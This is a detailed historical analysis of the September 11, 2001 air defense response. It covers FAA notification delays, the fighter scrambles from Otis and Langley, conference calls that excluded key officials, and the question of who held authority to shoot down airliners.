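FAA staff at Dulles and Reagan National airports warned the Secret Service about the fast-moving plane. Controllers at Reagan National also directed an unarmed National Guard cargo plane to follow it, but nobody at the FAA asked the military for help. The cargo plane's pilot identified it as a Boeing 757 and reported at 9:38 that it seemed to have crashed into the Pentagon.

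NEADS learned by chance that American 77 was missing. Its technicians had phoned Washington Center to ask about American 11, which had been mistakenly reported as still flying toward Washington. During the call, at 9:34, a manager at the center said, "we also lost American 77," but did not describe it as a hijacking. Two minutes later Boston Center told NEADS that an unidentified plane was six miles from the White House. Boston's military liaison had overheard the news on an FAA teleconference. At 9:39 NEADS asked Washington Center, which was responsible for that airspace, about the plane, but the staff there knew nothing about it.

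The monograph calls the FAA's failure to tell NORAD about American 77 "egregious, even in hindsight," given two suicide hijackings and a search that had lasted more than thirty minutes. That judgment is fair to the Command Center and headquarters after 9:21, but somewhat hard on Indianapolis Center, whose staff believed for most of the search that the plane had crashed.

### United 93 and the request nobody made

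The controller at Cleveland Center heard the attack on United 93 over his radio. He was handling sixteen flights, several of which needed new routes because Boston and New York had stopped traffic, and he had been too busy to answer the crew's first call. At 9:28 he and several pilots heard what sounded like screaming or a struggle. About half a minute later came more sounds, including someone shouting "get out of here." He could not tell which plane they came from, but then he noticed that United 93 had dropped 700 feet. He called the plane several times and got no answer, and at 9:30 he began asking other crews what they had heard. At 9:32 a voice announced a bomb on board. The controller understood, but he answered that the message was unreadable and asked the caller to repeat it slowly. He also told his supervisor.

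*8.1 FAA Awareness*, the chapter on United 93, describes how news reached FAA headquarters quickly this time. The deputy director of air traffic at headquarters had opened a phone line to the Command Center at about 9:18. At 9:25 headquarters asked the Command Center to have the centers report anything unusual directly to it, and the Command Center passed the request on at about 9:31. Cleveland's report of a possible bomb on United 93 reached headquarters by 9:34, about two minutes after the announcement. Through the usual channel, Cleveland did not notify the Great Lakes Region until about 9:39.

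At about 9:36, Cleveland Center asked the Command Center whether anyone had requested fighters, and offered to call a nearby military base itself. The Command Center replied that only much more senior FAA officials could decide to ask for military help, and that those officials were already dealing with it.

Over the next thirteen minutes, the Command Center told headquarters that United 93 had turned around, that it was descending, and that it was 29 minutes from Washington. At 9:49 someone at headquarters said a colleague was leaving to discuss the flight. A Command Center manager asked whether they wanted to think about scrambling aircraft. The person at headquarters answered, "Oh, God, I don't know." The manager said somebody would probably have to decide in the next ten minutes, and the person at headquarters replied, "ya know everybody just left the room."

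The monograph notes that the timing fits Garvey and her staff joining a White House conference. At 9:53, FAA headquarters told the Command Center that the deputy director for air traffic services was talking to Belger about scrambling aircraft. No request for aircraft followed, and United 93 crashed at 10:03:11.

Officials at headquarters might have thought that someone else had already called the military, but both speakers in the 9:49 conversation treated the decision as still to be made. Staffing may have played a part. The hijack coordinator, General Canavan, was away on temporary duty. His stand-in, Lynne Osmus, was on sick leave that morning but came in anyway, according to Kara's *Correspondent’s Corner*. With a more settled arrangement, headquarters might have asked the military for help with American 11. Canavan's absence less easily explains what happened at 9:53, when senior officials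 had known about United 93 for 19 minutes and were discussing fighters.

Cleveland's managers could have phoned the military without asking, as Boston's had done an hour earlier, but they asked first and got the answer that the written procedure required. The center's military liaison called NEADS at 10:07, four minutes after the crash. Cleveland had lost the plane's radar echo at 10:03:10 and told the Command Center so by 10:06, according to the timeline in Kara's *9-11*. The liaison did not know the plane had crashed. He gave NEADS its last known position, and the crew searched their scopes for it. At 10:15 Washington Center told NEADS that the plane was down, and the technician on the line asked when it had landed.

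### The delays side by side

In the table, each notification delay runs from when someone at the FAA first believed the flight was hijacked or lost to when NEADS first heard about it.

| Flight | First belief at the FAA | Word to national level of the FAA | First word to NEADS | Delay | Warning before crash | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | 8:25 | 8:28 Command Center, 8:32 headquarters | 8:37:52 | 13 min | Almost 9 min | Reporting upward first, then finding a military contact |
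| United 175 | 8:53 | 9:01–9:02 Command Center | 9:03 | 10 min | None | Overload at the center and the regional office |
| American 77 | 8:56 (lost) | 9:16 Command Center, 9:24 headquarters | 9:34 (as lost) | 38 min | Under 4 min that it was lost, none that it was hijacked | Missing radar data, then nobody telling NEADS |
| United 93 | 9:32 | 9:34 headquarters | 10:07 | 35 min | None | A request nobody made |

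The starting times involve some judgment. Counting from 8:55, when the operations manager heard of United 175, would make the delay for that flight eight minutes. On September 18, 2001, the FAA listed the times when each flight was probably known to be in distress: 8:25, 8:52, 8:56 and 9:32. The list also says NEADS heard about American 11 at 8:40, a time taken from the NEADS log and about two minutes later than the taped call.

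American 77's 38-minute delay had more than one cause. Missing radar data account for about the first nine minutes. For another quarter of an hour the plane's radar echo was visible, but people at Indianapolis Center were searching in the wrong place or believed the plane had crashed. In the last 13 minutes the Command Center feared a hijacking, but nobody told NEADS. Better radar software would have helped with the first part and perhaps the second, but not with the last 13 minutes or with United 93, whose position the FAA knew for most of its final half hour.

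The two longest delays came last, when the FAA had the most reason to call the military. At 8:25 a controller had only one strange transmission as evidence. By 9:34 two planes had hit the World Trade Center, a third was missing, and FAA headquarters had a report of a bomb on a fourth. Overload and missing data reasonably excuse much of what went wrong before 9:20, but little of what happened afterwards.

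### Stopping takeoffs and emptying the sky

FAA staff handled civilian traffic far better. Boston Center stopped departures from all airports under its control just after the second crash, and New York Center closed its airspace to all traffic at 9:05. American Airlines had begun holding its planes in the Northeast at about 9:00. It extended the order nationwide between 9:05 and 9:10, and United followed.

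At about 9:25 a Command Center manager asked headquarters whether it wanted to stop takeoffs nationwide. While executives there discussed the question, the Command Center gave the order. Ben Sliney, its national operations manager, told the Commission that he had expected the attacks to continue. The FAA could not find American 77, and there were reports that hijackers might have taken other planes. He believed he had the authority to stop all departures, so he used it.

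At 9:42 the Command Center learned from television that a plane had hit the Pentagon. Sliney then ordered every plane in the air to land at the nearest airport. Nobody had ever given such an order, and controllers had to find runways for about 4,500 airliners and private aircraft, all of which landed without incident. The 9/11 Commission praised the order and the controllers who carried it out.

Neither order could have saved United 93, which was already in the air at 9:25 and under the hijackers' control by 9:42. The Command Center made both decisions within minutes, on incomplete information, but between them it told Cleveland Center to wait for a decision about fighters. The difference seems to have had less to do with boldness than with what its staff thought they had the authority to decide. Sliney considered air traffic his responsibility. Asking for fighters was up to headquarters,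 and the Command Center was still leaving it to headquarters at 9:49, after everybody there had left the room.

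## Why the fighters were late and in the wrong places

The two alert pilots at Otis heard about American 11 before anyone in their chain of command gave them an order. When Boston Center called the FAA's approach control facility on Cape Cod at 8:34, a supervisor there began phoning around the base. The news soon reached one of the alert pilots, Lieutenant Colonel Timothy Duffy, who radioed the other, Major Daniel Nash, to suit up. They were halfway to their jets when NEADS ordered them to battle stations, which meant strapping in and waiting for the order to take off. Jones estimates that the calls around the base saved several minutes.

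NEADS gave the battle stations order at 8:41, almost four minutes after Boston Center's first call. Its staff had been expecting an air defense exercise that morning, and several wondered whether the hijacking was part of it. Colonel Marr checked that the hijacking was real before he put the pilots on alert. The exercise probably helped more than it hurt, because the command room overlooking the operations floor was already fully staffed.

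Marr then phoned General Arnold in Florida, who told him to launch and said they would get permission later. The scramble order went out at 8:45:54, eight minutes after the first call, and American 11 hit the North Tower less than a minute later. The fighters took off at 8:53.

NEADS did not know where to send the fighters. "I need a direction, a destination," the officer directing them complained, according to the 9/11 Commission. To find a plane on its own radar, NEADS needed either a working transponder code or a latitude and longitude. Boston Center could still see American 11's primary echo and tried to read out its position, but NEADS technicians were still searching for the echo when they heard that a plane had hit the World Trade Center. NEADS could also have helped Boston Center, where controllers had been trying to work out American 11's altitude since 8:21. Its radars could measure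 a plane's altitude without a transponder signal, but Jones found that most of the center's staff did not know this.

### Holding off Long Island

Arnold and Marr had no target for the two F-15s, so they sent them to Whiskey 105, a block of military training airspace over the Atlantic that runs from south of Martha's Vineyard nearly to New York. Arnold thought the pilots had to hold over the water until they heard otherwise, but Marr believed Major Nasypany, on the operations floor, could send them straight to New York City if he thought it best.

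About three minutes after takeoff, Duffy learned from Boston Center that American 11 had crashed. He asked NEADS what his mission was now, and NEADS told him to hold. Nasypany wanted to keep the fighters out of the crowded civilian airspace around New York and had no target for them. The fighters were south of Long Island when United 175 hit the South Tower at 9:03. Air & Space Forces Magazine put them 71 miles from the city, about eight minutes away.

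By 9:08 Nasypany had decided that the fighters should be over Manhattan in case more planes were coming. They circled from 9:09 to 9:13 while the FAA cleared the airspace, then left the holding pattern about 115 miles from New York and arrived at 9:25. The 115-mile figure and the 71-mile figure for their distance at the second crash come from different reconstructions. If both are right, the fighters were farther from New York when they left the holding pattern than when the second plane hit.

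It is not clear how fast the Otis fighters flew. *Exercise Jump-Starts Response to Attacks* (Scott, 2002) reported that they went to New York supersonically, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sept. 11, Minute by Minute* calculates that they covered the last 115 miles at 575 miles an hour, which is below the speed of sound. Both could be true of different parts of the flight. In a Commission interview record held by the National Archives, Major James Fox, who ran the NEADS weapons section, remembered calling for the fighters to go "super" toward New York. He said the usual ban on supersonic flight over land below 30,000 feet did not fully apply in a real emergency. Flying supersonically early on would only have brought them to the holding area sooner.

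### The launch against a plane that had already crashed

Nasypany wanted to launch the Langley fighters soon after the second crash and send them to New York too. His superiors in the command room refused, and at 9:09 they ordered the pilots only to battle stations. Marr did not want all four of his alert fighters to run out of fuel at the same time, and the Otis pair was already burning theirs. In *9-11*, Kara calls the decision prudent. Launching at 9:09 would not have put the Langley fighters over Washington anyway, because Nasypany meant them for New York.

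At 9:21 Boston Center phoned NEADS and mistakenly reported that American 11 was still in the air and heading for Washington, and that another plane had evidently hit the tower. When the NEADS technician asked whether this meant American 11 had not been hijacked, the caller said it had, and guessed that it was over New Jersey or farther south. "This could be a third aircraft," he added. American 77 was flying toward Washington at that moment, but he was not referring to it.

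American 11 had crashed 35 minutes before the 9:21 report that it was still in the air. Doubts about the crash began almost at once because nobody had positively identified the plane that hit the North Tower. Early reports described a small commuter plane, and some New York Center controllers who had watched American 11 disappear from their screens thought it might have landed at Kennedy airport. By about 8:56, the FAA was telling NEADS that it could not confirm the crash. Boston Center got the 9:21 report from FAA headquarters, but the Commission never found out who there had started it. American Airlines headquarters knew by 9:16 that its plane had hit the tower, and the FAA's Command Center was on the phone with the airline at about that time, so someone could have checked the report before passing it on.

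Nasypany wanted to launch the Langley fighters at once and put them over Baltimore, as a barrier between Washington and a plane coming from the north. He also wanted to send the Otis fighters south to chase American 11. Marr doubted the report because a plane that far south would have been beyond Boston Center's radar, so he rejected the chase. But he and Arnold approved the Langley launch. This was a sensible response to a doubtful warning, because launching on a false report would use some fuel and leave NEADS without a reserve, while ignoring a true one could leave Washington undefended.

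The order reached Langley at 9:24, and three fighters were airborne at 9:30. The detachment had four planes but only two pilots on alert. Captain Craig Borgstrom, the supervisor of flying, took a third F-16, armed only with its gun, because someone in the NEADS command room had asked how many jets the detachment could put up. He normally stayed on the ground to pass information to the pilots, so they were left without the person best placed to tell them what was happening. Borgstrom later said they had no mission when they took off.

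NEADS was still looking for American 11 at about 9:46, an hour after it crashed. Nasypany was urging his crew to find it and calling it "the key to this whole thing."

### How an order to fly north became a flight east

Nasypany ordered the fighters to fly a heading of 010, just east of north, which leads up the Chesapeake Bay toward Baltimore. They flew due east over the ocean instead. The Commission gives three reasons for this, and Kara's *9-11* shows how each led to the next.

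A full scramble order included a target, distance, direction and altitude, but NEADS had no position for American 11 and could give only the direction and an altitude of 29,000 feet.

The control tower at Langley then had to enter a flight plan with both a direction and a distance in the air traffic control system. The staff used a standard plan they knew would work, "090 for 60," or due east for 60 nautical miles, because trying different distances until the system accepted one might have wasted time. The plan suited the base because the alert hangars stood at the western end of an east–west runway, and taking off to the east kept fighters clear of heavy local traffic. Kara explains in *9-11* that a scramble order and a flight plan had different purposes. The flight plan got the fighters safely into the air traffic system, and weapons controllers were then supposed to tell them where to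 go. The tower staff knew from experience that someone always redirected the pilots after takeoff.

Soon after takeoff, the approach controller at Norfolk asked the lead pilot, Major Dean Eckmann, which direction he wanted to fly. Eckmann had sat in his cockpit for about twenty minutes with little information about what was happening, and he was waiting for Borgstrom to catch up. He and the controller agreed that the flight plan was newer than the scramble order and therefore replaced it. The fighters turned slightly right and headed out to sea. When Eckmann later heard the recording, he acknowledged that he had missed an opportunity.

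Everyone in this chain had a reasonable explanation for their actions. The tower staff relied on a correction being made later. The Norfolk controller gave the pilot a chance to make it, but the pilot had no information that would have prompted him to. The people who knew that the fighters were supposed to protect Washington were in Rome, New York, and were not yet in contact with the pilots.

A technician at NEADS noticed at about 9:34 that the fighters were on the wrong course. They were entering a training area run by Giant Killer, a Navy control facility whose staff had heard the scramble order but were not expecting them. NEADS asked Giant Killer to turn them toward Baltimore. Two minutes later, Boston Center reported an unidentified plane near the White House. Nasypany took emergency control of the airspace, for the only time that morning, and ordered the fighters to Washington. When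 he discovered where they were, he said he did not care how many windows they broke, meaning they should fly supersonic.

American 77 hit the Pentagon at 9:37:46. Jones cites radar maps that show the fighters beginning their turn north just after 9:37:50. They were then about 150 miles from Washington, farther away than when they took off.

More mistakes followed on the way back. At 9:46 a controller gave Eckmann the coordinates for a patrol over Washington but swapped two digits of the latitude (38°25′ north instead of 38°52′), which put the patrol point 27 nautical miles too far south. According to Kara's *9-11*, the pilots recognized that the heading was wrong, and the controller corrected it at 9:52. The fighters reached Washington just before 10:00. Two of them were transmitting the same transponder code, which confused Washington Center. Eckmann's own jet was briefly considered suspicious,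 and the fighters ended up intercepting one another.

### The plane that NEADS could follow

At about 9:41, Boston Center warned NEADS that Delta 1989 might have been hijacked. It suspected the flight because, like the first two hijacked planes, it was a Boeing 767 that had left Boston on a transcontinental route, and because a hijacker had spoken of having "some planes." The suspicion was reasonable, but Delta 1989 had not been hijacked.

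NEADS handled Delta 1989 almost as its procedures intended. The crew kept the transponder on and kept talking to controllers. NEADS tracked the plane continuously, gave it a special tracking classification and sent its track to NORAD's operations center in Colorado, which it did for none of the four hijacked planes. Nasypany phoned air bases around the Great Lakes to ask for fighters outside the alert force. The Michigan Air National Guard offered two F-16s that were already flying but had used up their ammunition in training. Two more fighters took off from Toledo at 10:17, one minute before Delta 1989 landed safely in Cleveland.

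The flight did change course, which might have looked suspicious. But controllers had turned it to keep it clear of United 93.

Delta 1989 also put NEADS in touch with Cleveland Center, which was tracking United 93. NEADS called to warn the center about the Delta flight, and staff there later asked which fighters were coming and how soon. At about 9:58, roughly five minutes before United 93 crashed, a NEADS technician called again to say that fighters were on the way, and learned that the Delta pilot was fine and was landing as a precaution. Nobody can have mentioned United 93 on these calls, because NEADS did not hear about the flight until 10:07. The center staff on the phone may not have been the ones handling it.

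### How early a warning would have had to come

This report uses the Commission's times to estimate how much warning the fighters needed. The calculations below assume a straight flight to the target at 9 miles a minute, NORAD's planning speed. That speed matches the 2002 estimate that 71 miles would take about eight minutes.

For Otis, 15 minutes passed between Boston Center's first call and takeoff. New York was 153 miles away:

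153 miles ÷ 9 miles a minute = 17 minutes

15 minutes + 17 minutes = 32 minutes

NEADS had almost 9 minutes' notice before American 11 crashed at 8:46:40. To have fighters over New York by then, it would have needed the FAA's call about 23 minutes earlier, at about 8:15.

Langley is about 130 miles from the Pentagon. This figure comes from an accusation in the September 11 Digital Archive that NORAD flew too slowly, and map coordinates give nearly the same distance. At 9 miles a minute, the flight takes a little over 14 minutes. The Langley pilots took off 9 minutes after the false report, but they had been at battle stations since 9:09. From ordinary alert, they might have needed about 15 minutes to take off, like the Otis pilots.

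| Target | Impact | Preparation | Flight | Latest useful warning | What NEADS heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Tower | 8:46:40 | 15 min | 17 min | 8:15 | American 11 hijacked, 8:37:52 |
| South Tower | 9:03:11 | 15 min | 17 min | 8:31 | United 175 hijacked, 9:03 |
| Pentagon, pilots at battle stations | 9:37:46 | 9 min | 14 min | 9:14 | American 77 lost, 9:34 |
| Pentagon, pilots on ordinary alert | 9:37:46 | 15 min | 14 min | 9:08 | American 77 lost, 9:34 |

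These are minimum times for reaching the target. The pilots would still have had to find the right airliner, identify it and get permission to fire. Flying faster would have saved some time, but the Otis fighters, which took off at 8:53, would have had to average about 900 miles an hour to reach New York before the second crash, and the pilots would have had to know they were needed there.

### Which delays mattered

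No realistic improvement would have gotten a fighter to American 11 in time. The 8:15 deadline was about when the hijackers attacked, ten minutes before a controller recognized the hijacking. Even if the flight attendant's 8:19 call had been relayed immediately, it would have come too late.

The South Tower was the target the fighters had the best chance of reaching in time. Boston Center knew about the hijacking of American 11 by 8:25. If it had called NEADS then, the Otis fighters could have been over Manhattan at about 8:57, six minutes before United 175 arrived. A call at 8:28, when Boston Center notified the Command Center, would have brought them there at about 9:00. NEADS could also have saved time, since it ordered the scramble eight minutes after the first call. But the pilots were getting into their jets during that time, and Marr thought that putting them at battle stations had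 saved about three minutes. An immediate order might therefore have gained five minutes and brought the fighters to New York at about 9:05, slightly too late.

If fighters had been over Manhattan at 8:57, they would have been responding to American 11, which had already crashed. To stop United 175, someone would have had to tell the pilots that a second airliner was coming and authorize them to destroy it. New York Center did not begin to suspect that United 175 had been hijacked until 8:53. Boston Center's delay took away the fighters' only chance to be in position, but they probably would not have had a good chance of stopping the plane even if they had been there.

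The fighters' hold off Long Island made no difference to either tower. If they had flown straight to New York after takeoff, they would have arrived at about 9:10, seven minutes after the second crash. The detour left the city without air cover for another 15 minutes, but no other hijacked plane was heading there.

Even on a direct course from Langley, the fighters would have reached Washington at about 9:44, seven minutes too late to defend the Pentagon. The mistaken flight east delayed the patrol over Washington by about 15 minutes, which used up the head start that the false report had accidentally given them. If Marr had waited for the 9:36 report of the plane near the White House, and the fighters had then flown straight to Washington, they could have arrived at about 9:56, slightly earlier than they actually did.

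A call to NEADS about American 77 at 9:21, when the Command Center began to fear a hijacking, would not have brought fighters in time. The latest useful time to call was between 9:08 and 9:14, when Indianapolis Center still believed the plane had crashed and was alerting search and rescue. A call to NEADS then would have helped only if it had led someone to launch fighters toward Washington, and a report of a plane down somewhere near West Virginia gave no reason to do that. The mistaken belief that American 77 had crashed therefore did more to keep fighters from arriving in time than the Command Center's later failure to call.

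United 93 is different because the fighters were already in the air. FAA headquarters learned of the bomb threat at 9:34, while the Langley pilots were still flying out to sea. It had 29 minutes to tell NEADS before the plane crashed.

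## The conference calls that left out the people who knew

Three conference calls could have carried that news to the military. FAA headquarters opened one at about 9:20, the White House another at 9:25, and the Pentagon's National Military Command Center (NMCC) a third at 9:29. Each was meant to include several agencies, but before 10:00 none had the right officials from both the FAA and the Defense Department. The 9/11 Commission concluded that none of the calls meaningfully coordinated the response.

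### The FAA's call and its other line

Security staff at FAA headquarters set up the first call, as the hijacking procedure required, and phoned the NMCC early on. Major Charles Chambers answered there and soon gathered that nothing was happening on the line. He had more pressing work, so he told a newly assigned noncommissioned officer to listen. Kara, who interviewed her for the Commission, writes in *Coronavirus, Chaos, and Strange Attractors*, a series of posts on his website, that nothing happened on the call all morning. The FAA manager in charge of the call also remembered little traffic and said the military took part only briefly before the Pentagon attack. Belger, the FAA's acting deputy administrator, was frustrated to learn later that morning that the military had not been on the call.

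The FAA did most of its own coordinating on a different line, an internal "tactical net" that headquarters had opened at 8:50. The NMCC was never on it and had only the other line, which was quiet and less useful. Recordings described in *9-11* suggest that even insiders had trouble telling the FAA's lines apart. At 9:18 a regional manager phoned to ask which net he was on. At 9:21 an FBI official called headquarters, was connected to the tactical net and left his line open, so for nearly eight minutes the FAA could hear people in the FBI's operations center getting organized and discussing the date of the previous attack on the World Trade Center.

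The Air Force had a liaison officer at FAA headquarters who could have told the military what the FAA knew. She was on her way to work when American 11 crashed, and reached the building five or ten minutes later. She told Zinser's investigators that she went to her office and watched the news with colleagues, "hanging back" at first because something awful seemed to be happening with the air traffic system. She went up to the tenth floor and joined the headquarters call right after American 77 hit the Pentagon.

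In May 2003 the FAA told the Commission that the liaison had joined an FAA line "immediately" after the first crash and had established contact with NORAD. If so, the military would have had someone on the line for about 50 minutes before the Pentagon attack. Three FAA executives learned from the liaison that the statement was wrong, but none corrected it. Two said they had expected her to do so when the Commission's staff interviewed her. She said nobody at the FAA had raised it with her, and she did not bring it up in the interview. Zinser thought the executives had a duty to correct the record themselves.

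### The White House video conference

Richard Clarke, a counterterrorism adviser to the president, ran the second call from the White House Situation Room. The participants included the CIA, the FBI, the departments of State, Justice and Defense, and the FAA, which joined at 9:40, about two minutes after the Pentagon attack. Garvey, the FAA's administrator, and Belger both took part at various times. They were senior enough to ask for fighters, but the Commission found that nobody involved in managing the crisis represented the Defense Department during the first hour. It could not establish who did represent the department.

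The video conference participants first discussed the physical security of the president, the White House and federal buildings. By 10:03 they had heard that two or three more planes might be missing and had begun to discuss rules for the fighters over Washington. Nobody passed any of their information to the NMCC during the first hour. The 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement 17* calls the conference important but finds that it had no immediate effect on the emergency defense.

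The equipment was part of the problem. Kara, who had operated one of the system's stations for several years from the late 1980s, describes it in *9-11* as a Cold War system designed above all to protect secrets. Participants could not contact their staff and had only the information they had brought with them. If a door opened at any station, the conference stopped until everyone knew who had come in. The system took 15 to 30 minutes to start. According to Clarke's memoir, as Kara summarizes it, Garvey reported on the two planes that had hit the World Trade Center and said there were eleven other possible problems. She did not have the details that the Command Center was then collecting.

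Clarke had asked for the highest-ranking official from each department. Kara thinks this "effectively decapitated each agency at a critical time," though he concedes that he might have done the same. His description is harsh, but it fits the scene at FAA headquarters at 9:49, when everybody had just left the room.

### The Pentagon's call

The NMCC's call mattered most because it connected the military's commanders with the White House. Navy Captain Charles Leidig was standing in that morning as the NMCC's deputy director for operations. One of his officers, Commander Patrick Gardner, recalled that Leidig asked for a conference at 9:20, but the staff took until 9:29 to start one. Leidig opened by saying that two planes had hit the World Trade Center, hijackers had seized American 11, and fighters had launched from Otis. He asked the FAA for an update, but nobody answered because the operators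 had not added the FAA to the call.

A minute later Leidig announced that American 11 was still in the air and heading for Washington, the same false report that had prompted the launch of the Langley fighters. Because of it, he replaced the "significant event" conference, which was for gathering information, with an air threat conference call, a secure call for use when aircraft are hostile. The first call ended at about 9:34 and the second began at 9:37, though times for the second call could be off by three minutes either way. Some agencies failed to hang up in between, which slowed the change.

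The 9/11 Commission's *Notes* explain that the NMCC had no conference ready for a terrorist attack inside the country. Officers remembered pulling binders off shelves to find one that made sense. Gardner was uneasy about the choice of a threat conference because those were for attacks from abroad, and he worried that this one carried overtones of nuclear war. When Leidig reopened the call, he said that "an air attack against North America may be in progress."

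NORAD and officers in the shelter under the White House were on the conference call, which lasted eight hours. General Richard Myers, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, joined shortly before 10:00, and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld shortly before 10:30. The president and vice president took part at times. NORAD asked three times before 10:03 whether the FAA was on the call.

The FAA was absent for the first 48 minutes, from 9:29 to 10:17. The Commission attributes this to equipment problems and operators' difficulty finding secure phone numbers. According to Kara, NMCC officers also told the Commission's staff that they had first tried to convene the air threat conference at the TOP SECRET level, which was too high for the FAA. They reconvened it at the lower SECRET level, but the FAA still could not join.

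The TOP SECRET setting can therefore explain only the first few minutes. Secrecy may have mattered for longer, though, because even at the lower level the FAA needed a secure phone and someone cleared to use it. According to *9-11*, the only office anyone could find with the necessary clearance was the Command Center's Central Altitude Reservation Function, which reserves airspace, mainly for military flights. Rayford Brooks, a mid-grade employee there, joined the call at 10:17.

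Brooks had no experience of hijackings or responsibility for them, could not reach the FAA's decision-makers, and lacked the information that senior FAA officials had. The NMCC asked him who was controlling the aircraft over Washington, and he correctly answered Washington Center. When Leidig mentioned two fighters over the city, Brooks said he did not know about them. He was in a secure area at the back of the Command Center and would have to go out on the floor to find out. At about the time he joined the call, Command Center staff were telling FAA headquarters that United 93 had crashed.

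Without the FAA, the NMCC relied on NORAD, which had little useful information. At 9:39 NORAD reported a possible hijacked plane flying from Kennedy airport to Washington. No such plane existed, and Kara suspects the report was a garbled version of the one about American 11. At 9:44 NORAD added Delta 1989, which had not been hijacked either. When an officer in the White House shelter asked at 9:48 about further hijackings, Leidig mentioned the Delta flight and called it the "fourth possible hijack." By Kara's count, the other three were American 11, United 175 and the nonexistent plane from Kennedy. That list left out United 93 and American 77, which had hit the Pentagon, where Leidig was sitting, ten minutes earlier.

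The people on the call did get some things done. At 9:49 General Eberhart ordered all of NORAD's alert fighters to battle stations. Ten minutes later the White House asked for a fighter patrol over Washington, an escort for the president's plane and the start of emergency plans to keep the government running. The Langley fighters were then arriving over the city, but at 9:58 NORAD's representative had said he would give their arrival time later. The FAA could not have fixed that problem, because NORAD headquarters was behind on what its own sector in New York was doing.

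### How news of United 93 reached the Pentagon

FAA headquarters had the report of a bomb on United 93 by 9:34. The news reached the NMCC almost half an hour later from the White House, which had heard it from the Secret Service, which had heard it from the FAA.

Soon after the second crash in New York, a senior Secret Service agent who coordinated the president's movements opened a phone line to his counterpart at the FAA. The FAA official told him that more planes were unaccounted for and possibly hijacked, and the agent asked someone to tell the Secret Service's operations center. According to the 9/11 Commission, the warning never reached the agents guarding the vice president.

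At 10:02, the Secret Service began telling the White House shelter about a plane heading for Washington. The NMCC heard about the hijacking at about 10:03, just as United 93 crashed. At 10:07, NORAD's representative said on the call that NORAD had no indication of a hijacked plane heading for the capital. In the same minute, Cleveland Center first told NEADS about United 93.

The reports were also wrong by the time they arrived. The Secret Service was getting projected positions for United 93, probably from an FAA display that showed the plane's expected path instead of its radar echo. *9-11* traces the projection to a new flight plan to Washington that Cleveland Center had entered in the computer. The display continued to show the plane flying this route after the crash, and landing records at Reagan National airport list it as arriving at 10:28. Just before 10:15, someone at FAA headquarters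 told a colleague to pass on that United 93 was 20 minutes from Washington. It had crashed in Pennsylvania more than eleven minutes earlier, and White House officers were by then using the NMCC's call to relay permission to attack it.

A controller at Cleveland or a manager at the Command Center in Herndon could have quickly corrected the officials in the shelter, since the Command Center had a report of black smoke by 10:08. But word from anyone who had seen the smoke would have had to pass through three conversations to reach those officials.

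### The line between Boston Center and NEADS

The most productive link of the morning was an unplanned one between Boston Center and NEADS, which kept talking by phone after the center's first call. According to Kara, most of the information passed between Colin Scoggins, a military operations specialist at the center, and Master Sergeant Maureen Dooley, a section head at NEADS. Both worked close to people with radar scopes, and they did not have to wait for an operator to set up a conference call.

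Boston Center's military liaison had even suggested the call to Washington Center in which NEADS learned by chance that American 77 was missing. But the false report about American 11 and the mistaken suspicion of Delta 1989 also came from Boston Center. Its staff knew their own airspace well, but they depended on what they could pick up from the rest of the FAA for anything farther away and had little means of checking it.

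Kara thinks the line should have run between the Command Center and NEADS. Ben Sliney at Herndon ran the national airspace that morning, and Colonel Marr at NEADS defended the eastern part of it. In Kara's view, the country had a chance only if those two men were in contact and shared a picture of the attack, and nothing the NMCC did helped them. Their line would have been as direct as Boston's line to NEADS, and the FAA staff on it would have had a far wider view. Errors might still have reached NEADS, since nobody at Herndon had stopped the false report about American 11.

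### Would more calls have helped?

From about 9:20, the FAA and the NMCC were both on a secure hotline that the CIA had activated for intelligence watch officers around Washington. The NMCC assigned a general to it. The FAA's end was at an intelligence desk on the third floor of its headquarters, seven floors below the operations center. According to *9-11*, the people on the line mostly asked each other what was going on, and what little they knew was secondhand. A secure connection between the two agencies was not enough without someone on it who knew where the planes were.

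Extra calls also made coordination harder. Gardner told the Commission's staff that the White House video conference and the NMCC's call were "competing venues for command and control," and that the NMCC kept losing its senior people to the video conference. When Rumsfeld and Myers took part in it, they had to leave the room where officers were running the military's response. Those officers could not hear the video conference and had to wait for someone to come back and tell them what was said.

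Gardner's complaint is a good argument against a fourth or fifth conference, but not against adding one well-informed person to the NMCC's call. How much that would have helped depends on the flight. At 9:30 an FAA representative might well have confirmed the false report about American 11, since it came from FAA headquarters. He could have said that American 77 was missing, but by then the Langley fighters could not have reached Washington before the plane did.

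An informed representative could have told NORAD about the bomb report from United 93 when the call resumed at 9:37, some 25 minutes before the crash. A Command Center manager was already giving headquarters frequent updates on the flight and could have given them to NORAD as well, so the representative did not have to be an administrator or a deputy.

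## Who authorized shooting down airliners, and with what authority

Even if NORAD had known about United 93, NORAD's pilots had no permission to fire on an airliner. Only the president or the secretary of defense, known together in 2001 as the National Command Authority, could give that permission. The 9/11 Commission describes the usual chain of command for the use of force as running from the president to the secretary to the responsible commander, who for North American airspace was General Eberhart at NORAD. The vice president was not part of that chain.

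Officials had trouble saying where this rule was written down. In August 2003, 9/11 Commissioner Richard Ben-Veniste asked the Commission's staff for the document that gave the president shootdown authority. The Commission's *Memorandum for the Record*, now in the National Archives, contains the preliminary answer. A Defense Department lawyer told the staff that nothing in Title 10, the part of federal law on the armed forces, dealt with it, and that any written authority was probably in National Security Council papers. Two staff members thought the authority came from the president's role as commander in chief and his oath of office. Federal law sets out the chain of command, as the journalist Swann (2022) points out, but apparently no law covered who could order the destruction of a plane full of civilians.

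On September 11 the order therefore had to come from George W. Bush or Donald Rumsfeld. When American 77 hit the Pentagon at 9:37, Bush was in a motorcade from a Florida school to his plane. Rumsfeld was in his Pentagon office, about to leave.

### Where Rumsfeld was

Rumsfeld heard about the second crash in New York during his daily intelligence briefing and continued with it. After the Pentagon was hit, he went outside to the crash site and helped carry stretchers. Emergency plans called for evacuating him immediately to a safe place, according to Graff (2019), in *Behind the 9/11 White House Order to Shoot Down U.S. Airliners*. When people asked for him, his staff heard he was "out of the building" and assumed he was somewhere secure. A security agent who had followed him outside kept answering radio calls about his whereabouts, but the communications center could not hear the replies.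 NMCC staff were still looking for him at 9:46.

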